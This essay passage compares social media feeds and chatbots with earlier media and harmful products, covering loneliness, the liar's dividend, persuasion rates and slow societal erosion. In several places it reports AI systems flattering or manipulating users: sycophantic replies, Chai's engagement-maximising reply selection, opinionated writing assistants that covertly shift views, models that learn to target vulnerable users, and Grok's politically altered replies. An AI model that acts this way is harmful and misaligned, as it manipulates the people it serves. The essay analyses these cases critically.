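By contrast, De Freitas and colleagues found benefits in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Loneliness also fell after each conversation over a week of daily use. These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely that evening while a habit of asking the chatbot reduces their contact with other people over several weeks.

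### What companies gain from pleasing users

Chatbot companies earn money from users mainly through subscriptions and advertising, which create different incentives. A subscriber usually pays a fixed monthly fee, while every extra message uses computing power that the company must pay for. The company therefore wants the subscriber to renew, but doesn't necessarily want longer conversations. With advertising, longer conversations can bring in more money, just as longer visits can for a social media feed.

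In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would remain free of ads. A company that relies on subscriptions instead of ads still has an incentive to please its users, because someone who is attached to a chatbot is less likely to cancel.

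At least one company has trained chatbots to prolong conversations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes a test on the companion app Chai. A second model estimated which replies would keep users talking, and the app rejected replies with low scores. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. The researchers did not measure whether users were better off.

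Companies can also reduce sycophancy when they measure it. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its new model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of test prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence of progress on open flattery, though such tests could miss behaviour aimed at a few users. Many users disliked the change when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Some complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days OpenAI restored paying users' access to GPT-4o.

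## Effects on shared knowledge and trust

Feeds and chatbots can harm individuals, such as a teenager who can't stop scrolling or a sister who never gets an apology. They might also damage things people hold in common, including shared knowledge, meaning what a public can take for granted and check when somebody challenges it.

Almost nobody counts the votes in a national election. People accept the result because observers watched the count and a court can order a recount. If half the country stopped believing any count, the other half would be harmed too, because they could no longer rely on the losing side to accept defeat. Individuals could not fix this by quitting the platforms themselves.

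Shared knowledge depends on people believing reliable sources more readily than unreliable ones, not on how much they trust sources overall. A public that believes a dishonest official, for example, knows less than one that doubts the official. Falling trust in the media therefore doesn't show by itself that anything has gone wrong.

### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Once people know that AI can fabricate recordings, someone caught in a genuine one can claim it is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) mentions a case in Gabon, where a video showed the president looking healthy and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped to spur a failed military coup.

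Schiff and colleagues measured the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real politicians making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake, while a comparison group saw no reply. One version of the reply emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

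| The politician's reply | Support after a written report | Support after a video |
|---|---|---|
| "Fake", because nobody can be sure what is true | +0.17 SD | No significant change |
| "Fake", and opponents are to blame | +0.21 SD | No significant change in 2021, +0.14 SD in 2022 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the remark and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either reply. The replies made even supporters of the other party more favourable to the politician.

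The evidence that people believed the lie is less clear. In the experiment with the most precise question, 44% of those who saw no reply thought the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who saw a reply. The earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no significant drop in belief. Calling the story fake also did not work significantly better than a plain denial, so part of the liar's dividend may long predate AI.

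The evidence of wider damage is weaker still. Trust in the media was no lower when the politician made false claims than when the politician said nothing. However, one lie might be too little to reduce trust, and at most a third of people in the comparison groups trusted the media anyway. In another experiment, the same team found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

Video protected the truth fairly well in these experiments, but they took place before anyone could cheaply generate realistic video. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how Ardol, a politician in Sudan, tweeted that authentic footage was AI-generated. He argued that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased". Most commenters rejected the claim because they thought AI could not have produced the recording's inside jokes and local jargon. That reason will become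 less convincing as AI improves.

One remedy is to attach a digital signature to genuine recordings, but this makes unsigned ones less credible, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains using Bayes' rule. Suppose that 70 of 100 recordings of politicians are genuine and 30 are fake, and that a detector passes all the genuine ones and 3 of the fakes. A recording that passes has a 96% chance of being genuine (70 ÷ 73). If 63 of the genuine recordings carry a signature, the unsigned ones that pass are 7 genuine recordings and 3 fakes, so an unsigned recording that passes has only a 70% chance of being genuine. If a bystander filmed a police beating on an old phone, the recording would be unsigned and the police could deny it more easily.

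A false claim of forgery can help the person who makes it even if it convinces no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander on trial who says that a recording of an unlawful order is a clone of his voice. Even if the judges reject the claim, the prosecution may have to spend time and money proving that the recording is real.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not easily fooled and, if anything, are too reluctant to change their minds. This is a good reply to the fear that fakes will deceive everybody, but it does little to address the liar's dividend, which depends on people doubting too much.

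### Many people relying on a few systems

When millions of people get their answers from the same few systems, they make the same mistakes. Suppose a town has ten experts, each advising a tenth of the residents, and each is independently wrong on one question in ten. More than half the town will be wrong on only about one question in 7,000. If everyone then switches to a chatbot that is wrong on one question in 20, each resident makes half as many mistakes, but the whole town makes them together, and asking a neighbour no longer reveals them. Every resident is better off switching, so individual choice won't restore the old variety.

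A slant can spread in the same way. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work to 2,582 people and to topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice the bias, according to *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Warning participants beforehand or debriefing them afterwards did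 not reduce the shift, Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why. Writers who use an assistant spend less effort searching their own memories for ideas and more effort judging and developing the ideas it offers. They may therefore not think of an argument that the assistant never suggests.

Mor Naaman, the Williams-Ceci study's senior author, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The article warns that a biased model could sway a whole population if enough people used it. The experiments don't show how large that effect would be, because every participant had to write about a public issue, which most people seldom do. The hidden arguments about basic income had little effect partly for the same reason.

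Grok's behaviour in May 2025 is the clearest case of central control over a shared system. In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed the instructions for the version of the chatbot that replies to posts on X, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. As a result, the chatbot made unprompted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes.

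xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had himself accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to Space Daily, but xAI did not say who made the change. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

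The episode shows that a single change can alter what a chatbot tells a very large audience, though not that the audience believed it. The insertions were so out of place that users noticed at once, whereas a slant confined to questions about South Africa would have been harder to detect. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders check for such changes, but it doesn't reveal a slant that comes from training.

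Shared systems can also spread accurate beliefs, and chatbots have talked some people out of conspiracy theories. A population may share more knowledge if it relies on one accurate source than on a thousand unreliable ones. But that knowledge then depends on the source staying accurate, and on outsiders being able to tell if it doesn't.

### Arguments for slow erosion

Some researchers fear that small changes will accumulate over years until institutions fail. Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues (2021), in *Stewardship of global collective behavior*, want the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline", a field like conservation biology that has to give advice before it fully understands the problem. Hendrix (2021), in *Study of Social Media, Collective Behavior Should be a 'Crisis Discipline'*, quotes much of their argument:

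1. Human ways of sharing information developed in small groups, but digital networks now connect billions of people.
2. A change of scale can by itself affect whether a group makes accurate decisions and cooperates.
3. Messages once faded or became garbled as they travelled, which may have stopped some false alarms. Digital messages travel fast and intact.
4. Companies design algorithms mainly for profit, with too little incentive to keep society informed.

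The final premise is that complex systems can absorb only so much disturbance before they change suddenly and often irreversibly (University of Washington, *Communication technology study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline researchers argue*, 2021).

These premises are a good reason to expect large effects, but they don't establish that the effects are harmful. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the consequences "poorly understood". The evidence that noise prevents false alarms comes from schools of fish, whereas human societies have courts and newspapers that can investigate an alarm. The premise about fragility also counts against drastic remedies. When Cheong and Jones called for an immediate reduction in the scale of social networks, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021) answered in *Reply to Cheong and Jones* that rapid shocks to complex systems are a classic cause of cascading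 failure.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies similar reasoning to AI. She argues that small disruptions can spread between economic, political and military systems, reinforce one another and weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her scenario, set in 2040, synthetic material has become so convincing that people can no longer reliably verify public records or messages from friends, while surveillance, unemployment and cyberattacks weaken society in other ways.

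Kasirzadeh compares this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. Climate scientists can measure the gases and estimate how much warming they cause, but no comparable measure exists for a society's resilience, and Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work. The scenario shows that a gradual path to collapse is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

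Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more specific reason why societies might stop correcting such harms:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
2. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
3. The systems then drift away from what people want, and AI pursues any harmful incentives they already contain more effectively.
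4. Failures spread. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.
5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would weaken if AI systems could create, spread and select ideas without people. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations online, the material entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, and the argument depends on AI replacing human work and thought on a scale that ranked feeds never approached, so evidence about feeds cannot test most of it.

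In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice threats, argue about them and organise against them, and the resulting conflict can slow or redirect a technology. Lawsuits against platforms and Australia's age limit are examples. Kulveit and colleagues expect societies to develop "antibodies" to new dangers, as they did to spam, but fear that AI will change culture faster than these can form. Australia's experience gives some support to both sides, because the government acted but most children stayed on the platforms.

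Other critics think the current problem is exaggerated. Ceren Budak and colleagues argued in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that a small minority with strong motives to seek it out sees most of it. The Russian Twitter campaign of 2016 fits this pattern, since its audience was very concentrated. This is strong evidence against the idea that false posts have already corrupted what most people believe. It is weaker evidence against the fear of a slanted chatbot, because people can use one without looking for slanted content. A small minority can also do serious damage if it turns to violence.

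Falling trust is not good evidence that social media feeds are eroding it. American trust in the federal government fell steeply during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, decades before Facebook existed. People may also distrust an institution because it has failed them.

### How to tell a slow effect from no effect

Anyone can explain away a null result by saying the harm is too slow to see, so the theory needs predictions that could be wrong. One is that the effect grows and reaches people who don't use the product. Suppose half of a country's regions get a new AI assistant five years before the rest, and annual surveys test how well people distinguish true reports from false ones. A one-off loss of 0.02 SD would leave the gap between regions at 0.02 SD, while a loss of 0.02 SD a year would widen it to 0.06 by the third year and 0.10 by the fifth. Surveys that could detect a gap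 of 0.05 SD would miss both effects in the first year but detect the growing one by the third. If the gap stayed near zero for users and non-users, the theory would be wrong about that product and that outcome, at least over five years. Companies usually release products too widely for this comparison, so they would have to stagger a release on purpose.

Researchers could detect a shared slant by looking for mistakes that only one chatbot makes. If its users started to repeat those mistakes more often than similar people who used another chatbot, that would be evidence of influence. If the mistakes then spread to friends who didn't use the chatbot, its influence would have extended beyond its users.

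Researchers could test for the liar's dividend by showing people a mixture of genuine and fabricated videos every year. If people came to doubt both kinds equally, they would be losing a means of checking claims, but they would be adapting if they came to doubt mainly the fabricated ones.

Sudden collapse is the hardest prediction to test, because a fragile society might look stable until it fails. Ecologists can partly solve this problem because some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. A similar measure for society might be how long belief in a false report takes to fade after a correction. If that time grew longer year after year for similar reports, it would support Bak-Coleman and colleagues' premise about fragility, and a decade without such a trend would count against it.

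## Comparison with earlier media and harmful products

Chatbots are too new for anyone to have observed how twenty years of use affects a country. Radio, partisan television, cigarettes and leaded petrol are old enough for researchers to measure some of their long-term effects, and people on both sides of the debate about feeds and chatbots cite them as comparisons.

Comparisons with earlier media and harmful products help show how large an effect is plausible. If a partisan television channel moved an election by half a percentage point, a claim that a feed moves elections by twenty points needs unusually good evidence. Comparisons can also show that a mechanism works, for example that broadcasts can increase violence in places where few people can hear them. They can't settle whether feeds or chatbots are harmful, because the new technologies differ from the old ones in ways that may matter.

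The table compares them on six points. "Speed of feedback" means how soon the product, or the company behind it, responds to a user's reaction.

| | Reach | Adapts to each person | Speed of feedback | Control | Harm to non-users | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda radio | People near a set and within range | No | Slow | One government or party | Yes, through votes and violence | Broadcasts can stop, but deaths are final |
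| Partisan television | Large minorities | No | Days, through ratings | A few owners | Yes, if it changes elections | Opinions can shift back, but laws last longer |
| Cigarettes | More than a billion smokers | No | Slow | Several large companies | Yes, through smoke | Risk falls after quitting, but some damage remains |
| Gambling machines | A minority of adults | Slightly | Seconds | Many operators | Yes, mainly to families | Players can stop, but rarely recover losses |
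| Leaded petrol | Almost everyone | No | Slow | A few producers | Yes, through air and dust | Lead stays in soil and bones |
| Ranked feeds | Billions | Yes | Seconds | A few companies | Some evidence, mainly of social exclusion | Ranking can change in a day, but users keep the accounts they found |
| Chatbots | More than a billion | Yes | Seconds | A few companies | Plausible, but little measured | Instructions can change in a day, and most measured opinion shifts fade |

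### The persuasion rate

Studies of the media measure different outcomes in audiences of very different sizes. To put them on one scale, economists use the persuasion rate, the share of people whom a message convinces among those who receive it and are not already convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a review of the evidence, calculate it like this:

persuasion rate = (y₁ − y₂) ÷ [(e₁ − e₂) × (1 − y₀)]

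Here y₁ and y₂ are the shares of the treated and comparison groups who take the action the message promotes. e₁ and e₂ are the shares of those groups who received the message, and y₀ is the share who would have acted without it.

In one example, a campaign posts letters that raise turnout in the treated group by only 1 percentage point. If just 10% of that group received a letter, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 50%, meaning that the letters persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

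A message with a high persuasion rate can therefore have little effect on an election if few people receive it, while a feed with a low rate could change many votes because so many people use it.

### Radio in Weimar and Nazi Germany

German radio carried almost no politics until 1929, when the Weimar government added pro-government political news and kept the Nazis off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his government took over the stations and began to broadcast Nazi propaganda. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used these two changes to measure the effect of radio by comparing how the Nazi vote changed in districts with good and poor reception.

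In September 1930, after a year of pro-government radio news, the Nazis won 18.2% of the vote. Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3% without radio, a difference of 4.1 points. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi control, the party won 43.9%, and they estimate it would have won 41.0% without radio. The 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since November.

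Assuming four voters listened to each registered radio, the persuasion rate was 36.8% for the 1930 message not to vote for extremists and 9.8% for the 1933 message to vote Nazi. Putting people off a party is easier than winning their votes for it, because someone who is put off can stay at home. The 1933 campaign was also short, and many of the poor workers it targeted had no radio. The gap therefore doesn't show that democrats made better broadcasts.

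Radio hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them in 1933, whichever year's reception map the researchers used. Radio could protect a weak democracy or help destroy it, depending on who controlled the stations.

The effect of propaganda also depended on where listeners lived. In places with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers identified partly from pogroms during the Black Death, better radio reception led to more deportations of Jews and more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. In places without that history, it led to fewer. The broadcasts there seem to have put people off, which is hard to explain if radio only told listeners that the authorities would not punish antisemitic acts. This fits the finding that VK increased hate crime only in Russian cities where nationalist feeling was already strong.

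### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government, with militias and many ordinary civilians, killed at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called for the killing and made clear that the government would not punish those who took part. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused.

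Rwanda is very hilly, so a ridge can block a radio signal from one village but not the next. Yanagizawa-Drott treated this variation as practically random and compared reception with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for genocide crimes. He estimated that the radio station RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, roughly 10% of all participants. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

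The broadcasts drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in places where people could hear the station, and their influence on nearby villages drew in about 16,000 more. This is the best historical evidence that media can do harm well beyond their audience. The spread to nearby villages did not appear among civilians who acted outside the militias.

Other researchers doubt that radio mattered so much. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that reception is a poor measure of listening. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, about 20% of the population had reception, yet 34% of households owned a radio. People probably carried radios to hillside fields or walked to places with a better signal, and they passed on what they heard. Danning also tested whether reception helped predict which of two places had more participants in the genocide.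 The model was right 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it.

That result weakens confidence in the estimate but doesn't refute it. A factor that caused a tenth of the violence might improve a prediction very little, and random errors in measuring who listened would tend to make the estimated effect too small. Danning's stronger evidence comes from other studies. When Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed the same data for larger districts, she found no significant link between reception and the amount of killing, although her earlier work had linked reception to the killing starting sooner.

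The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide and found that most had been recruited by people they knew locally. The most extreme radio broadcasts came after most of the killing. Straus concludes in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) that radio was not the main driver of the genocide but had "some marginal and conditional effects", including attacks in and around the capital.

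The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. An estimate of 10% means that other causes account for 90% of participation, and Yanagizawa-Drott also thinks that the station persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. The exact figure is uncertain, but a small audience can matter a great deal if it includes people ready to organise violence.

### Partisan and commercial television

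The conservative channel Fox News started in October 1996 and reached American towns at different times as it struck deals with local cable companies. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns with and without it. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in towns that had gained the channel. Nationally, that came to about 200,000 votes, probably enough to decide the close 2000 election.

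The estimated persuasion rate of Fox News depends on how viewers are defined. If they are people who remembered watching the channel in the past week, it convinced 3% to 8% of those who were not already Republican to vote Republican. If they are people whose diaries recorded at least half an hour of viewing, the figure is 11% to 28%. Some of the effect came from people who would otherwise not have voted. A later book chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, estimates this part separately from the persuasion of people who would have voted anyway.

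Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News on cable did have it. With better data, the same method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu used a different natural experiment. People watch a channel more when it has a low number on their cable box, and the numbers mostly reflected the order in which channels had joined the system. They used this to fit a model of viewing and voting, which implies that Fox News added 0.46 points to the Republican vote in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because the channel's audience roughly doubled and its content moved to the right. The later figures depend more on the model because almost every cable customer had the channel by then, leaving few places without it for comparison.

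In their model, viewers choose news that suits their politics, the news moves them further in that direction, and they then watch more of it. Over ten simulated years, this feedback loop raised an index of polarisation in policy views by about 2.5%, similar to the increase in national surveys, although the surveys measured that increase imprecisely. When the researchers removed viewers' preference for like-minded news, the split between left and right largely disappeared. A feed could strengthen such a loop by selecting like-minded material for its users. But showing Facebook users fewer like-minded posts did not measurably change their attitudes, so the loop may be weaker on Facebook.

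Silvio Berlusconi's commercial television channels spread across Italy in the 1980s, years before he entered politics, and mostly showed entertainment. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that places with early access later gave more support to his party, as Danning notes. The difference was about one percentage point in 1994 and persisted over five elections. People who had grown up with the channels also did worse on cognitive tests and were less involved in civic life. If the findings are right, a medium that fills people's time can affect politics without carrying a political message, and an experiment lasting a few weeks would not detect such an effect.

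### X's feed on the same scale

When researchers turned on X's ranked feed for people who had used the chronological one, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 percentage points. Gauthier and colleagues report that the share in the comparison group was 19.6%. If everyone had used the feed they were told to use, the persuasion rate would be:

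0.055 ÷ (1 − 0.196) ≈ 7%

The confidence interval around the 5.5 points is wide, and it puts the rate anywhere from 1% to 13%.

Some participants did not use the feed they were assigned, which raises the figure. Among those whose settings the researchers could observe, 89% did. If that was true of both groups, 89% of one and 11% of the other used the ranked feed, a gap of 78 percentage points instead of 100. The same change in opinion then came from fewer people switching, so the rate is about 9%. With the 85% compliance that participants reported themselves, it is almost 10%.

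| Message | Outcome | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| German radio, 1930 | Not voting for extremist parties | 37% |
| German radio, 1933 | Voting for the Nazis | 10% |
| Independent Russian television channel, 1999 | Voting for opposition parties | 8% |
| Fox News, 2000 | Voting Republican | 3–8% or 11–28% |
| Free subscription to the Washington Post, 2005 | Voting Democratic | 20% |
| Door-to-door canvassing in New Haven, 1998 | Voting at all | 16% |
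| X's ranked feed, 2023 | Considering the Trump investigations unacceptable | 7–10% |

The rates for the Russian channel, the newspaper and the canvassers come from DellaVigna and Gentzkow. On this scale, X's feed looks about as persuasive as an ordinary partisan news source, with an effect that is neither negligible nor unusually large.

The comparison is rough, however. The row for X shows one of the larger effects in the experiment, and it measures a survey opinion, which is easier to change than a vote. Turning ranking off barely changed the same opinion. The choice of outcome also matters a lot. Adena and colleagues note that the Russian channel's rate is 8% if the outcome is a vote for the opposition, but 65% if the outcome is anything other than a vote for the government's party.

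*Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) shows that the usual formula does not, in general, give the causal rate of persuasion for any particular group of people. One difficulty is that it combines an effect on those who received the message with the share of everyone who was unconvinced, and the two groups may differ. It also counts only net changes, so a broadcast that wins over ten people and repels four gets the same score as one that wins over six and repels nobody.

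Chatbots have higher persuasion rates than radio and television, at least at first. In the 2026 comparison with campaign advertisements, conversations with chatbots raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points. That is a persuasion rate of at least 20%, because the rate counts only people who didn't already support the policy. But the researchers measured support immediately after the conversations, while the studies of radio and television measured votes. In an earlier experiment on the same question, more than half of the effect disappeared within five weeks.

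### Cigarettes, gambling machines and leaded petrol

Lawyers who sue social media companies often compare them with the makers of cigarettes and opioids. Ortutay (2026), in *Big tech's tobacco or opioid moment?*, quotes Jayne Conroy, who has represented plaintiffs in both the opioid and social media cases. Conroy says that both industries knew about the risks and carried on, and that the medical science is similar because both kinds of addiction involve dopamine. Dopamine's involvement proves little, since food and music also affect the dopamine system. The social media companies deny that their products are addictive.

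Four questions help to test the analogies.

| Product | Does more use do more harm? | Does it harm others? | Did companies know? | Is any level of use safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Yes, steeply | Yes | Yes, for decades | None known |
| Gambling machines | Yes, through losses | Mainly families | They can track heavy losses | Probably, for most players |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes, almost everyone | Yes, from the 1920s | No known safe level of lead |
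| Ranked feeds | For some people and outcomes | Some evidence | Of particular problems | Probably, for many users |
| Chatbots | Little evidence yet | Some evidence from flattering advice | Of particular problems | Probably, for many users |

Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, and smoking even one cigarette a day carries about half the extra heart disease risk of smoking twenty. Research on feeds has found nothing comparable. Six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state only slightly, and some of the heaviest teenage users of social media are very happy with their lives. Cigarettes of a given brand are also much the same, whereas two people using the same app may see entirely different content.

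The tobacco analogy works better for the companies' conduct. In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. Facebook's leaked documents also describe problems that the company did not disclose at the time, but they don't establish how common or severe the harm was. A rule that treated every internal study as an admission would also give companies a reason to stop doing research.

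Gambling machines are the closest match for the design of feeds. They offer quick rounds, unpredictable rewards and no natural place to stop. Harm from the machines is also concentrated, and Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on them. Self-control problems likewise account for a much larger share of some people's social media use than of others'.

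Platforms differ from gambling machines in how they make money. A gambling machine's operator earns exactly what the players lose, while a platform can earn advertising revenue from someone who enjoyed using it. Most chatbot use resembles gambling even less, because people usually come with a task and leave when they finish it. The companion app Chai, which selected replies to prolong conversations, is an exception.

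Leaded petrol is the best analogy for harm that people can't avoid by changing their own behaviour. Students who would prefer a campus without TikTok have a similar problem, because one student quitting doesn't remove it from campus. But scientists could measure lead in a child's blood, and drivers lost little when refiners found other ways to make engines run smoothly. Nobody has an equivalent test for damage to public debate, and the obvious substitute for ranking, a chronological feed, also has drawbacks.

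None of the three analogies accounts for the good that a chatbot's persuasive ability can do. Depending on its instructions, a chatbot can talk someone into a conspiracy theory or out of one, whereas lead exposure never benefits children. In that respect, chatbots are more like opioids, which relieve severe pain but can also cause addiction. Doctors and regulators ask who should use an opioid, for what and under whose supervision.

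### Repeated panics over new media

Past generations worried about novels, cinema, comics and video games, and many of those worries now look exaggerated. The psychologist Amy Orben describes this pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In one of her examples, from 1941, a researcher judged more than half of the children in a study severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas.

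In Orben's account, a new technology becomes popular and people blame it for a social problem. Politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory to carry over from earlier media, so they start almost from scratch, and results take years. By then a newer technology has arrived, and the cycle begins again.

This is a good reason to start out sceptical, especially when critics reuse an old complaint about young people. But some warnings were correct. In 1925, the physician Alice Hamilton and other experts warned that leaded petrol would poison the public, and the United States began phasing it out only about half a century later. Radio did help extremists, and Durante and colleagues' results give some support to critics who thought entertainment television would make people worse citizens.

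People also remember past alarms selectively. They laugh at the panic over comics, but seldom think of an alarm as a panic if it led to a successful safety rule. Many old worries faded because people got used to the technology, without anyone testing whether it had done harm.

The history of panics can set a starting probability of harm, which evidence should then change. As an invented example, suppose that one alarm in ten is right. If researchers then find evidence that is nine times as likely when a product is harmful as when it is harmless, the probability of harm rises from 10% to 50%. Orben's account also mainly criticises slow research, which would be a problem whether or not a particular alarm was right.

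### What is new about feeds and chatbots

Adaptation to each person is new for mass media, since every listener to a German radio station heard the same broadcast. It clearly helps feeds hold attention, but personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. The stronger worry is that systems can single out vulnerable people, which a radio station could not do. In a simulation, language models learned to identify the 2% of users who would respond to encouragement to take drugs.

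Political campaigns have long paid for two-way conversations with voters. In the New Haven experiment, canvassers spoke to about 28% of the people on their list, and talking worked far better than mail, which had a persuasion rate of about 1%. Chatbots remove the limit on how many such conversations can happen at once, but it is still difficult to get people to start one. The change therefore matters most for companies whose chatbots people already use every day.

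Central control of media also predates online platforms, as Hitler's government showed in 1933. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate how much it might affect votes in a modern democracy. In their model, a single owner of all three main American cable news channels could have moved the 2008 presidential vote by 29 points, measured from the slant that most helped Democrats to the one that most helped Republicans. This extreme case is far outside anything they observed and assumes an owner who cares only about votes. Such an owner would lose viewers. Even Fox News would have gained about 35 minutes of viewing per viewer per week in 2008 if it had been more centrist.

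One owner can now adjust a system for everyone at once without outsiders seeing the adjustment, which is the important change from earlier media. Anyone with a radio could hear what the Nazis were broadcasting, and rival politicians can watch Fox News, but users of platforms and chatbots each see only their own feed or conversation. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can alter its algorithm even during an experiment without the researchers knowing. A system can also be slanted without anyone planning it. Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.
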